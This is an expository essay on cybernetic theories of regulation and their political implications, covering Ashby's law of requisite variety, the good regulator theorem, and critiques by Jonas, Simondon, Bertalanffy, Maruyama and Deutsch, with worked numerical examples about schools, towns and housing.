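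The simple form of Ashby's law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes, which is often untrue. Ashby also gave a more general form, using a table in which each column lists the outcomes of one response. If the same outcome appears up to *k* times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes, measured as a logarithm, falls by a further log *k*. For example, if one programme could bring four groups to the same standard, two such programmes might be enough for eight groups. A tortoise's shell works like this because it protects against many kinds of bites and blows without having to tell them apart, as does a cash benefit that replaces lost wages whatever the cause of the loss. People who use the law to argue that a complex society needs an equally complex government tend to forget that the simple form depends on this assumption.

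### A ruler who wants one outcome

A ruler in the ministry's position can widen the state's responses by training more kinds of teacher and paying for more programmes. This costs money, and the capacity of the regulator's communication channels soon limits what it can do. In an exercise for his readers, Ashby describes a general facing ten enemy divisions whose movements can together vary by 10 million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together send only 576,000 bits of intelligence a day. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

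Ashby wrote that, by the law, Hitler's control of Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though it was commonly said to be total. This is true of Hitler's personal capacity to choose but rather misleading about the regime, which had hundreds of thousands of officials to choose on his behalf. Delegation adds their capacity to the ruler's. In Ashby's example, a husband decides that a new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves his wife to pick the model. Together they make a more exact choice than he made alone, but she decides which car they will drive.

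A ruler who distrusts officials therefore gives up some control by delegating to them. Computers can read and answer far more messages than a staff of signallers, and they let a ruler widen the state's range of responses without consulting people who may disagree. The management theorist Stafford Beer later designed a system for Chile's economy around the problem of variety, and some designers of AI agents now cite Ashby's law.

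The ruler can also accept more outcomes. In politics this is often the best solution, though Ashby called lowering standards "somewhat trivial". A state that requires everyone to follow one religion has to treat every other faith as a disturbance. If it accepts any religion, most of that problem disappears, and it needs no new officials.

The ruler can instead restrict what people may do. The school ministry could admit only groups 1 and 2, give one of them programme A and the other B, and report that every pupil in its schools had reached standard *a*, while the other six groups of children stayed at home. This is the mechanism behind the fear of enforced uniformity. A government that wants one result but has few responses can get it by reducing the variety of the people it governs, and its statistics will look like those of a government that has learned to serve everyone.

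When Ashby wrote about reducing the variety of disturbances, he was advising a regulator of fixed capacity to look for constraints, meaning regularities that already exist and make the real variety smaller than it seems. The ministry might find that its eight groups differ in many ways but that only poor eyesight affects how they learn to read. It would then have two kinds of pupil and could bring them all to one standard with two programmes. Excluding six groups would also reduce the variety to two, but the children in those groups would be sent home.

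The law does not favour coercion. Doubling the programmes from two to four lowers the minimum from four standards to two, and so does halving the number of groups. The choice between them depends on the burdens each imposes, which the law does not include. A ruler will tend to choose restriction when other people bear the burden, though restriction is usually harder to enforce than it looks, since people evade bans in many ways and the police then need a variety of responses. Not every restriction is oppressive. For example, a rule that everyone drives on the left removes one choice but makes many journeys possible.

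### The case for holding a few things steady

The strongest theoretical defence of stability also comes from Ashby. A mouse that escapes from a cat may be warmer, in a different posture or missing an ear, but it has still survived. Everything about it can vary except its few essential variables.

Keeping a few variables steady usually requires others to vary. A driver on a winding lane keeps the distance to the verge almost constant by constantly turning the wheel. A fencer maintains a normal volume of blood by moving quickly and cleverly enough to avoid being wounded. On this view, a state can guarantee food, clean water and physical safety without opposing change. Ashby's method of trial and error only works for a system that survives its errors, and a farmer can risk trying a new crop if the children will be fed even when it fails.

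The defence covers a short list of essential variables with reasonably wide limits, and it weakens with each variable added. A driver required to keep a constant distance from the verge without moving the steering wheel would leave the road at the first bend. A government that treats its own popularity, the price of bread and the content of the newspapers as essential variables is in much the same position. It has fewer things it can change in response to disturbances, so it will be tempted to suppress the disturbances themselves.

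Even good regulation has the drawback of hiding disturbances, as the better water-bath did. Ashby remarked that a skilled provider's family may pass through hard times without noticing them. People who see only the outcome are unaware of disturbances that the regulator detects. A central bank that defends a fixed exchange rate can keep it steady until its reserves run out. Citizens judging such a system need to see how much effort the regulation takes as well as how steady the result is.

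Ashby also showed that if a regulator can hold the outcome at any value despite all disturbances, whoever sets its target has complete control over the outcome. This might equally be a dictator or an elected parliament, which could then change a country's direction quickly and without chaos.

Ashby did not think stability was good in itself. He gave the example of causalgia, a severe pain that can follow a nerve injury. It probably arises when signals leak between outgoing and incoming fibres and form a circuit through the spinal cord. The circuit has two stable states, one comfortable and one agonising. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) argued more generally that no organisation is good in any absolute sense, because one that works well in one context or by one criterion may be bad in another.

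Ashby once joined two of the homeostat's magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable and searched until it found settings that made it stable again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more, because the new settings depended on the constraint. A society that has adapted to censorship or rationing may likewise be unsettled when the restriction ends. The disorder shows that its institutions had come to depend on the restriction, but it is weak evidence that imposing the restriction was justified.

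### Whether a good regulator must be a model

Ashby's last well-known result seems to require much more of a government. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that regulating a system requires building a model of it. If the title were right, a state that wanted to regulate its society would have to build a copy of it, and could use that requirement to justify collecting almost any data.

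The theorem covers a narrower case, in which a regulator responds to a system's state and the outcome depends on both. Conant and Ashby measured the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when they are predictable and zero when the same one always occurs. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to about 0.97 bits if their probabilities shift to 60% and 40%.

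If a regulator chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes in some state of the system, it can choose one of them a little more often, make the outcomes more unequal in probability and so lower the entropy. It is therefore not yet as good as possible by this measure. All the actions that a best regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. The simplest of the best regulators has exactly one action for each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby called this correspondence a model.

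They admitted that regulators that are not models could do just as well, though they described these as unnecessarily complex. So the word "every" in the title is wrong by their own account. The word "model" also overstates the result, because the correspondence between regulator and system may be extremely crude. In the example of the eight groups, the ministry only has to know whether a pupil belongs in programme A or B, which is one bit of information per child, and the theorem does not require it to collect more. If a single action works in every state, the regulator need not observe anything.

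The good regulator theorem does not show that a regulator contains a model of the system, as johnswentworth (2023) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. That post gives a different condition under which the best and smallest regulator does have to build an internal model, roughly that its information must pass through a bottleneck. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that researchers have built many simple artificial creatures that perform their tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as signals arrive, but these beliefs are partly the observer's and may be trivial.

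Neither theorem determines which outcomes are good. In the version by Virgo and colleagues, the observer decides which states count as good, and another observer might decide differently. Conant and Ashby also began with a set of good outcomes, but replaced it with low entropy before the proof. Low entropy means only that outcomes vary little, so a school system that kept every pupil equally illiterate would count as a perfect regulator.

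## Philosophers on goals, growth and invention, 1953 to 1968

In Ashby's mathematics, whoever set up the regulator chose which outcomes counted as good. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers and a biologist objected that this left out the most important part, because living things and societies form and change their own goals.

### Serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher then teaching in Canada, published *A Critique of Cybernetics* in 1953. According to Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, he left the engineering to the specialists and attacked the larger claim that feedback explains torpedoes, animals and human thought in the same way. If true, that claim would have joined matter and mind in a single theory for the first time since the Aristotelians. Jonas said that cybernetics would overcome the old dualism if it succeeded, but he thought it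 failed. Hui (2024), in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, instead writes that for Jonas cybernetics had already overcome it.

Jonas's main argument starts with a torpedo that a human pilot steers towards a ship. The purpose is plainly the pilot's. If the pilot is replaced by a device that reads signals from the ship and turns the rudder, the torpedo may follow exactly the same course. But the device is one more mechanical part, and it would be strange if replacing the pilot gave the torpedo as a whole a purpose. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it and has none of its own. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had called such a weapon purposeful because signals from the target correct its course. Jonas replied that feedback may be necessary for purpose but is never sufficient.

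Jonas argued that machines lack needs. A torpedo can be switched off and stored and still be a torpedo, but a fox has to keep taking in food and air to remain a fox. He called the fox's condition "needful freedom", meaning that an organism is partly independent of its surroundings but cannot live without them. It acts because something matters to it. His argument depends on the premise that only a being whose own existence is at stake can have purposes.

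The best reply accepts this premise but denies that it puts purpose beyond the reach of science. Sachs takes the reply from the biologists and philosophers Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and their colleagues, who study how an organism maintains the structures that keep it alive. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the membrane's materials. Each structure depends on others and supports others. A candle flame does a little of this, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it cannot make a wick. The cell also needs energy from outside, so it can fail, which gives "need" a physical meaning. In a thermostat, by contrast, information circulates among parts that somebody else made and has to repair.

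If this is right, Jonas was wrong to think that no circular process could explain purpose, but right about thermostats and torpedoes. Sachs admits that it is not entirely clear why adding more mutually supporting structures should turn a flame-like process into an organism. Jonas relied on inner experience, holding that "life can only be known by life". Critics consider this a projection of human feelings onto everything alive.

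A state modelled as a feedback mechanism has no needs of its own, like the torpedo. Suppose that a program keeps the share of hungry households below 2 per cent. If the figure rises to 10 per cent, the program registers a gap, but it is the households that go hungry. Jonas complained in the same essay that cybernetics pictured society as a network of messages and left out what the messages were about and why anyone wanted them. A state without needs could still regulate well, just as a torpedo can hit a ship. But "the system requires it" is an incomplete reason for a policy until someone can name the people who require it.

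Real states, however, are more than control loops. Taxes pay the tax collectors, courts enforce the taxes, and schools train the next generation of officials. By Moreno and Mossio's standard, this may give a state something like its own purpose of continuing to exist. Citizens should find that possibility more worrying than Jonas's torpedo, because a state's need to survive can conflict with theirs.

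### A supersaturated society

Gilbert Simondon taught philosophy, Greek, Latin, literature and physics at a lycée in Tours from 1948 to 1955 (Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023, *Dossier Simondon*). He criticised the automaton partly on technical grounds. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he argued that automatism is a fairly low degree of technical perfection, because a designer who makes a machine fully automatic gives up many of its possible uses. A better machine keeps a "margin of indetermination", so that information from outside can alter how it works. The computers of the day had such a margin, since programmers could set the same machine to find cube roots or to translate a very simple text. Simondon compared the person who works among such machines to an orchestra's conductor, who sets the tempo but also responds to the players.

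Bardin and Ferrari quote Simondon as saying that a perfect automaton "functions but does not become". Its initial state already contains everything it will ever do. This describes a clock very well but Samuel's checkers program less well, since that program found moves Samuel had not foreseen. However, Samuel had fixed what counted as winning, and the program could not change that by playing.

Simondon took his alternative from physical chemistry. A reusable hand warmer contains a strong solution of the salt sodium acetate. Boiling the pouch dissolves all the crystals, and when it cools the solution is supersaturated, meaning it holds much more salt than would normally stay dissolved at room temperature. It can stay liquid for weeks and appear stable. When someone bends the small metal disc inside, a few crystals form, more salt joins them in the same pattern, and within seconds the pouch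 is solid and warmer than 50 °C. Nearly all of this heat comes from energy already stored in the liquid rather than from bending the disc. In a weak solution, the same few crystals would dissolve.

Simondon used the term "metastability" for this kind of apparent stability, which still holds unresolved tensions from which new structures can form. Bardin and Ferrari say he credited Wiener with the word, although chemists had used it since the 1890s.

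Unlike a society, a hand warmer stops changing once it is solid, until somebody boils it again. A living system, as Simondon saw it, keeps developing only while it "conserves the tensions in the equilibrium of metastability". Something therefore has to renew the tensions, and Bardin, in *Philosophy as Political Technē*, finds two sources in Simondon's work. Every child arrives with drives that education has to fit into the existing order, and technical work keeps producing unforeseen ways of acting. Culture, which for Simondon includes beliefs, myths and law, never fully reconciles these drives and new ways of acting with what people already do, which is partly why the society stays alive.

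### New norms in medicine and government

The idea that life can change its own norms came from Georges Canguilhem, the philosopher and physician who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects. Canguilhem defined health as the state that allows a living thing to pass to new norms. For example, a person who moves from the coast to a high mountain produces more red blood cells, and the new count is healthy there although it would look abnormal at sea level. Disease, in his view, confines a living thing to a single norm and a narrow range of surroundings. Canguilhem drew on the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, whose brain-injured patients often kept their belongings in rigid order because small changes overwhelmed them, so the stability of their daily lives was a symptom of their injuries.

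Canguilhem considered a society fixed in its normal state to be sick, unlike the sociologists who had thought of society as an organism and asked politicians to restore its normal state, as a doctor would. He also doubted that society has any organ for justice, its highest form of regulation. Bardin quotes him as saying that justice comes "from elsewhere", and he distinguished it from the courts and other institutions that carry its name. In a 1955 lecture, he borrowed the English writer G. K. Chesterton's remark that doctors may disagree about a disease but agree about what health is, whereas in politics people agree about the evils and dispute what a healthy society would be.

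Simondon argued that new norms arise within society and that government should help them form. In Bardin's translation of the central passage, he says that nothing justifies treating society as "the domain of an absolute homeostasis", and that an act of government, while it relies on homeostases, "uses and exceeds them". A living thing likewise depends on its steady temperature and blood sugar to develop, rather than to stay the same.

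Britain's Factory Act of 1833 may illustrate this. An 1819 Act had already banned children under nine from cotton mills, at least on paper, but it was still normal for flax and woollen mills to employ seven-year-olds. The 1833 Act extended the ban to most textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce it. It relied on courts and taxes that already worked steadily, but it made an ordinary practice illegal. A controller built to hold wages and output at their usual levels would never have produced such a law. Nobody in 1833 could work out all the Act's consequences, and Simondon accepted that an act of government always carries this risk.

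He also thought that refusing the risk was eventually fatal, because a stable system uses up its potentials and runs down. This is weak as physics, because entropy has to increase only in an isolated system, and societies take in food and fuel. A thermostat can hold a house at 20 °C for as long as the heating has fuel. Ashby's law of requisite variety supports the same conclusion better, because a society with a fixed set of responses will sooner or later meet a disturbance that none of them fits. But this argument holds only where conditions change, which was also true of Wiener's case against the ant state.

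Simondon complained that the exercise of authority had become false because rulers no longer received usable information about the people they ruled. Those people now lived and worked with machines, but the ideas that connected them to their rulers came from farming and handicraft. Cincinnatus, the Roman who left his plough to take command, had known the work of the people he led. Without such shared understanding, Simondon wrote, no "circular causality", or feedback, could form between the governed and authority. He was not hostile to regulation, and even called the machine a "stabilizer of the world" and hoped that technical knowledge would make culture more stable. Later critics of government by algorithm, who took up his idea of invention, have put less emphasis on this side of his thought.

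### Whether Wiener made homeostasis the purpose of society

Simondon's best-known charge is that Wiener saw good homeostatic regulation as the final purpose of societies and the ideal behind every act of government. In Bardin's translation, Simondon wrote that Wiener "seems to" assume this. Bardin and Ferrari drop the qualification and treat stabilisation as Wiener's goal for social systems.

Wiener's books contain evidence for the charge. In *Cybernetics*, he treated the lack of homeostasis in large societies as a defect. He described progress as happening on local, temporary islands of order in a universe that is running down. When he called for change in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his reason was survival. He wrote that people had changed their surroundings so radically that they must now change themselves to go on existing in them.

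If the charge concerns Wiener's ultimate values, the same book contradicts it. In his chapter on law, he set out what justice requires under the headings of liberty, equality and fraternity. By liberty he meant each person's freedom to develop all their human possibilities, and he wanted the state to limit it no more than necessary. This purpose goes well beyond balance and is close to what Simondon wanted. Wiener also distinguished life from stability. In *Cybernetics* he had described living organisms as metastable and said that their stable state is death.

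The charge is fairer as a criticism of Wiener's theory. Liberty and justice appear in his books as moral convictions, but his account of feedback doesn't explain how a society comes to hold or revise such aims. He calls this ability "know-what" without explaining how it works. In *Simondon Contra New Materialism*, Bardin (2021) places Wiener in a line from Descartes and Hobbes, who both saw nature as a machine with fixed laws, to modern projects of technical rule. That is less fair to Wiener, because he rejected a fully determined universe and doubted that his science could be used to govern anybody.

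In 1962, Simondon organised a conference on the concept of information at Royaumont, near Paris, and introduced Wiener there. Two years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener called for the basis of homeostasis to be reconsidered, which left the two men much less to disagree about.

### Growth, play and open systems

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy objected instead that homeostasis describes only a small part of what living things do. His *General System Theory* (1968) collected studies from some thirty years. In its foreword, he worried that a systems science centred on computers and automation would become the ultimate technique for fitting people into a "megamachine", a term he took from the historian Lewis Mumford. Politicians were already asking for a "systems approach" to pollution, traffic and crime, and a Canadian premier had just put it into his platform.

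Bertalanffy granted that homeostasis explains how an organism maintains itself, but denied that it explains growth, play or creation, which often increase tension instead of relieving it. He said that Michelangelo should have obeyed his father and gone into the wool trade if the principle was to avoid tension. In the early 1950s psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid students well to lie on a bed with almost nothing to see, hear or touch. Most could not stand it for more than two or three days, and some began to hallucinate. If behaviour aimed only at restoring balance, a person with food, warmth and quiet ought to be content. Bertalanffy took such experiments as evidence that organisms are active of their own accord.

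A cyberneticist can answer that stimulation is another variable to be kept within limits. Boredom is then a departure from those limits, and play corrects it. This explains fairly well why a child will play, but not why the child invents one game rather than another. If the cyberneticist adds a new set point each time a new activity appears, no behaviour can count against the theory.

Bertalanffy offered the open system, which exchanges matter with its surroundings, as a better basic model. A feedback machine regulates itself through a fixed arrangement of sensor, controller and connections, whereas order in an open system can come from the flows themselves. Suppose 10 litres of water run into a tank every minute and 5 per cent of the contents drain away. When the tank holds 100 litres, only 5 leave and the level rises. At 300 litres, 15 leave and the level falls. The tank settles at 200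 litres wherever it starts, although nobody chose that level and no part of the tank measures it. Bertalanffy used the term equifinality for reaching the same final state from different starting points. His biological example was the sea urchin, in which half of an early embryo can still grow into a complete larva.

The contrast is less sharp than he made it. If *x* is the amount of water, the change per minute is

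10 − 0.05*x* = −0.05(*x* − 200)

The right-hand side is the rule for a controller with its set point at 200, so an observer with only the figures could not tell the tank from a thermostat. But a thermostat contains a dial that sets its target, whereas changing the tank's level requires changing the inflow or the drain. Societies have both kinds of regulation. A central bank announces an inflation target, but a city's population may settle where arrivals balance departures, with no official responsible for the number.

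Bertalanffy's mathematical model of animal growth, first published in 1934 and still in use, is a more interesting test. An animal takes in food and oxygen through surfaces, and surface increases more slowly than weight. It breaks down tissue roughly in proportion to its whole weight *W*. With simple numbers, the rate of growth is

*W*<sup>2/3</sup> − 0.1*W*

| Weight | Tissue built | Tissue broken down | Growth |
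|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 125 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The animal grows without anyone raising a set point, which the nursing index could not do because its target was fixed. But the animal grows towards a ceiling, and returns to the same ceiling after an illness. The model describes growth in size very well but does not account for invention.

Bertalanffy also held that open systems can actively move to a higher level of order, while a feedback machine can do so only by learning from information that somebody feeds into it. The tank is open but cannot move to a higher level of order, so openness may be necessary for this but cannot be sufficient. Jonas would not have accepted the tank as a model of life either. *The meaning of life* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) shows that Jonas found the same reductionism in Bertalanffy's system theory as in Wiener's cybernetics.

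Bertalanffy's political conclusion depends less on biology. He thought that human society, unlike a colony of ants or termites, depends on what individuals achieve, and that it will fail if it makes them cogs. A government can accept this and still keep some things stable. Michelangelo, for example, needed regular meals and a paying patron. The danger is in judging everything by its distance from a norm, because a new kind of painting or research first appears as a departure from one.

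### Telling a good new goal from a bad one

Jonas, Simondon and Bertalanffy all thought that living things do more than hold to a given end, but they give little help in choosing a new one. Jonas's critique does not say whose needs should prevail when they conflict, as those of landlords and tenants do. Bertalanffy wrote of higher forms of existence but gave no way to judge which forms are higher. Simondon's model of change was a supersaturated solution, which will crystallise around any seed that fits, good or bad. New norms can also be bad ones, as they were when the Nazi regime took power in 1933 in a Germany full of unresolved tensions.

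Simondon could reply that the Nazi state then did its best to prevent any further invention. This reply in effect applies Canguilhem's test of health to politics, preferring norms that leave people able to adopt others. The test is the most useful guide any of these writers provides. The Factory Act passes, because a child kept out of the mill could grow up to do more kinds of work. Yet abolishing slavery for good removes an option from a society, and few people would call a country healthier because it could bring slavery back. A defender of the test can truthfully answer that slavery takes far more options from the enslaved than abolition takes from anybody, but this answer depends on counting the enslaved as people whose options matter, which slaveholding societies refused to do.

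Later, in 1979, Jonas proposed that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Although he was a critic of feedback, he chose a rule about preservation. The rule excludes catastrophes, but when humanity would survive under any of the policies being compared, people can use it to choose between them only as far as they agree on what "genuine" means.

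## Maruyama and Deutsch: growth and learning as subjects for cybernetics

Jonas, Simondon and Bertalanffy doubted that feedback could explain how anything new develops. In 1963, Magoroh Maruyama and Karl Deutsch each argued from within cybernetics that it could, provided that cyberneticists stopped looking only at feedback loops that hold things steady. Maruyama, a Japanese scholar, wrote about loops that create differences, while Deutsch, a political scientist, wrote about governments that change their goals.

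Maruyama (1963) complained in *The Second Cybernetics* that people more or less equated cybernetics with the study of self-regulating systems. He called that study the first cybernetics and proposed a second to study feedback loops that amplify small deviations. He took the terms for the two processes from embryology, using morphogenesis for positive feedback that builds structure and morphostasis for negative feedback that preserves it. In an example of morphostasis, a surgeon moves tissue that would have become an eye to the skin of an embryo, and if this is done early enough, the surrounding tissue turns it into skin.

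In 1987, Maruyama recalled feeling "somewhat fed up" with the dominance of Wiener's work on counteracting change. Ten American journals rejected the paper before *American Scientist* accepted it.

### A city on a uniform plain

Maruyama's main example begins with a large plain that is equally good for farming everywhere. An ambitious farmer happens to settle at one spot, and several others follow. One of them opens a tool shop, which becomes a meeting place, so someone opens a food stand next to it. A village grows there and makes it easier to sell crops, so more farms do well around it. The farms need industry, which turns the village into a city. A second city is now less likely to grow close by, because each needs countryside to support it.

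Maruyama explained the city by the feedback loop between farms and village, which made a uniform plain uneven. Geography does not explain the city's position, since the first farmer could have stopped anywhere, and that farmer's arrival alone does not explain why a city grew there.

Maruyama revised the usual scientific assumption that similar conditions produce similar effects, arguing that they may produce dissimilar ones. The older assumption had led scientists to look for a difference in the starting conditions when two people or two countries turned out differently. Maruyama's rule doesn't require chance, because even in a fully determined world, only identical conditions have to give identical results.

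To see how this happens, suppose the town of Northam has 1,010 people and the town of Southam has 990. If both grow by 3 per cent a year, Northam will always be about 2 per cent larger. Now suppose instead that jobs follow people, so that each year a number of people equal to a fifth of the population gap moves from Southam to Northam. In the first year 4 people move and the gap rises from 20 to 28. It keeps growing by 40 per cent a year, and Southam is empty by year 14.

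Real towns seldom empty like this, because rents and traffic eventually put people off the larger one. A second version of the model adds crowding, which is negligible at first and cancels the attraction completely when the gap reaches 1,000:

people moving = 0.2 × gap × (1 − (gap/1,000)<sup>2</sup>)

| Year | Attraction only | Attraction and crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,010 and 990 | 1,010 and 990 |
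| 5 | 1,054 and 946 | 1,054 and 946 |
| 10 | 1,289 and 711 | 1,263 and 737 |
| 14 | 2,000 and 0 | 1,490 and 510 |
| 20 | 2,000 and 0 | 1,500 and 500 |

If the 20 extra people had started in Southam, Southam would have become the large town. An official who arrives in year 20 finds two towns that return to populations of 1,500 and 500 after any small disturbance, and could easily mistake these for their natural sizes. A policy of keeping the towns at those sizes would protect the result of an accident. Maruyama thought that many distinctive cultures had formed this way, first diverging from their neighbours through amplification and later settling into their own equilibrium.

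A government could also keep the towns equal from the start, by moving back a quarter of the gap each year. If a hospital needs a town of 1,400 people, neither town would ever get one under this policy, whereas Northam would otherwise have been large enough by year 12. But the policy also keeps Southam from losing half its people, because the same loop that makes Northam grow makes Southam shrink.

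Maruyama also argued that an observer who sees only a finished pattern usually can't work out the rules that produced it, except by trying every possible set. He invented a flat organism made of square cells in four colours, with a few rules for when a line of cells grows straight and when it turns. From four short strips, it grew in 44 steps into a pattern that took much more information to describe than the rules did. A planner with a perfect map of today's city would have similar difficulty working out the rules by which it grew, though records of its growth would help a good deal.

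### The sign of a loop

Maruyama told the two kinds of loop apart by counting their negative links. A link is negative if a rise in one variable lowers the next. A loop with an odd number of negative links counteracts change, and a loop with an even number, or none, amplifies it.

He applied the rule to a growing city. More people produce more garbage, which breeds more bacteria, which cause more disease, which reduces the number of people. This loop has one negative link, so it restrains growth. More people also bring modernisation and better sanitation, which means fewer bacteria, less disease and still more people. This loop has two negative links, so it amplifies growth. Both loops operate at once, and which one dominates depends on their strengths, which may change and cannot be determined by counting signs. Capital, for example, makes further investment possible and so grows, until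 income tax takes enough of the profit to stabilise it.

Mistaking one kind of loop for the other can have political consequences. People can use the belief that society corrects itself to excuse inaction as easily as to justify control. Economists once argued, for example, that if the poor earned more they would have more children and fall back to their old standard of living. Maruyama held that this morphostatic model led governments to leave poverty alone. In most countries birth rates have since fallen as incomes rose, so the economists had the sign of the important link between income and birth rates wrong.

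### An initial push, and the vicious circle

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal had argued in 1957 that poor regions were caught in amplifying loops. Low living standards, poor health and low efficiency at work made one another worse, and racial or social discrimination could be part of the loop. Maruyama concluded from this that a government should give the economy an initial push in a carefully chosen direction and keep it up for a while. The loops would then continue the development without further pushing, and the gains would far exceed the cost of the push.

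In the model with crowding, a government can reverse the future of the two towns in year 0 by persuading 11 people to move from Northam to Southam, whereas in year 20 it would have to move more than 500. But a small early intervention in the wrong direction would also take a much larger one to undo later, and in year 0 there is little evidence about which direction is right.

Maruyama did not treat amplification as good in itself. His examples of it include mental illness and international conflict. Police software that sends patrols to places where earlier patrols recorded crime can also create an amplifying loop. Maruyama followed Myrdal in arguing that free markets in poor countries let a privileged few gain wealth and power while the poor fell further behind, whereas in richer countries education, insurance and welfare programmes reduced the differences. Here negative feedback helps people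 to develop their capacities, because it stops bad luck from building on itself.

Maruyama also accepted Myrdal's conclusion that world free trade benefits rich countries and harms poor ones, a view that favoured planned economies and controlled trade. The later history of South Korea and Taiwan supports only part of this view. Their governments strongly promoted chosen industries, but much of their growth came from exports to rich countries.

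Maruyama himself preferred a mixture. In biology, he wrote, evolution goes fastest when several colonies with a moderate rate of mutation occasionally exchange members. He thought human cultures, too, progress best with enough separation to become different and enough contact to learn from one another. Similarly, he thought a machine that could invent things should combine random search, amplification and some deviation-counteracting feedback, because random search is flexible but wasteful, and amplification is efficient but keeps going in whatever direction it first took. The claim about cultures rests on analogy, but it gives a reason to value variety that differs from Ashby's. Ashby valued variety because varied disturbances require varied responses, whereas Maruyama thought differences produce further differences. In 1987 he complained that readers had immediately understood the mathematics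 of amplification but hardly noticed this part.

### Steering a government

Deutsch began teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1943, and Wiener became his friend and collaborator. In *The Nerves of Government*, Deutsch proposed looking at states a little less as a problem of power and a little more as a problem of steering. Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, reports Deutsch's complaint that political models still relied on devices already known by 1850.

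One such device was the pair of scales. In an equilibrium model, an outside disturbance makes the system swing before it returns to rest, and how long this takes is unimportant. Deutsch objected that such a model leaves no place for growth because it describes only the return. It also handles sudden change badly, since it can describe almost nothing that happens after the balance has broken. His criticism applies more to the image of the scales than to the economics of his day. As Maruyama acknowledged, Jan Tinbergen had been working on the mathematics of mutual causation since the 1930s.

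Time is central to feedback models because a correct response can do harm if it comes too late. *Cibernetica e ordine sociale* (Carradore, 2013) sets out the four measures Deutsch used to describe how well a system follows a moving target. Load is how much and how fast the target moves. Lag is the delay before the system's response takes effect, and so how far the system falls behind. Gain is the size of the correction. Lead is the distance between the target's last reported position and the position the system correctly predicts for it.

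Suppose a city gains 1,000 households a year (the load). It builds enough homes for the households in its latest count, but the homes take three years to finish (the lag), so the city is always 3,000 homes short. It could build faster, or it could build for the number of households it expects in three years (the lead). If the forecast is right, the shortage disappears, but if people unexpectedly stop coming, the city has 3,000 empty homes. It could also raise the gain by building two homes for every missing one, but with a three-year delay this would probably overshoot.

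Like Wiener, Deutsch used the example of a driver on an icy road, but for him the difficulty was foreseeing a skid early enough to correct it gently. He also applied the scheme to runaway processes such as panics, inflation and arms races, and looked for ways to slow them before they ended in collapse or a new stable condition. He cited an announcement by President Kennedy in March 1962 as an example of under-retaliation, in which each side's response is smaller than the provocation. Kennedy said that without an early agreement to ban nuclear tests, the United States would answer the Soviet series of atmospheric tests with a smaller series of its own.

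### From pursuing a goal to changing it

In Deutsch's account, a goal-seeking system has some inner tension that reaching its goal would relieve, and negative feedback guides it towards that goal. Katzenstein, a former teaching assistant of Deutsch's, describes in *Karl Deutsch* (2014) three images that Deutsch often used for politics. Driftwood has no goal, a torpedo has a goal it cannot change, and a well-steered ship balances its own goals against what the sea and the traffic require.

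Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, quotes Deutsch on how political goals change. They may drift without anyone deciding to change them, as a population's culture or an elite's membership changes. In some organisations, however, the feedback process itself includes changing the goal, which goes a step beyond Wiener's feedback of policies.

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that raised money to fight polio, is a good example. After the vaccine of 1955 had largely succeeded, the foundation saw from the results of its own work that the old goal no longer needed so much effort, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. The change also kept the organisation alive, so a new goal may serve the people who choose it as well as the public.

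Deutsch also considered changes in which many goals and much of the political structure alter together, as in a reformation or revolution. He asked how likely a society was to go through such a change without destroying itself, and called the ability to do so its learning capacity. He defined it by the system's uncommitted resources, compared with those already committed and with the responses a new problem requires. For example, a health service in which every nurse has a full list of patients looks efficient, but in an epidemic it needs the spare nurses that an auditor would have removed.

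### Power and the failure to learn

Deutsch's view of power explains why a strong government may learn badly. He saw power as the ability to talk instead of listen. Someone who has it does not need to give way, and can make the surroundings or another person give way instead. He summed it up as being able to afford not to learn. Katzenstein paraphrases this as being unable or unwilling to learn, which is a stronger claim, since someone who can afford not to learn may still do so. But a government that never has to give way gets little practice in changing its mind, and Deutsch suspected that too much power had brought down some of the great empires.

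A government can fail at almost any point in the loop. It may receive more messages than it can handle, which delays decisions and, in Deutsch's view, may lead citizens to distrust democracy and withdraw into private life. It may trust its own internal reports more than news from outside, or old memories more than fresh information. Ideology can have the same effect, and Alker, in *The Power of Networks*, quotes Deutsch as judging whether an ideology is extreme by how far it lets unrealistic messages override urgent and relevant ones from reality. A government may also have no picture of its own limits. Carradore notes that modern nation states even tend to discredit such pictures, because they prefer to be thought of as having unlimited sovereignty. Some governments understand the danger but have already committed all their money and staff elsewhere.

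France in 1789 was one of Deutsch's historical cases. He remarked that one could write the history of revolutions as a history of poor internal intelligence in the governments that fell. This is only partly true of the French monarchy, which collected tens of thousands of lists of grievances from towns, parishes and guilds in the spring of 1789 and had known about its financial trouble for years. In 1787 the finance minister, Calonne, proposed a land tax that nobles and clergy would have to pay, but an assembly of notables, most of them privileged, refused to support it. By 1788 debt payments took about half of royal spending, so the crown had little left to commit to anything new.

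Deutsch's definition of power fits the notables better than his remark about intelligence fits the crown, because the notables could refuse to learn without suffering for it for at least another two years. The case also makes it hard to treat "the government" as one learner, because a minister had learned something that people who could block him did not want to act on.

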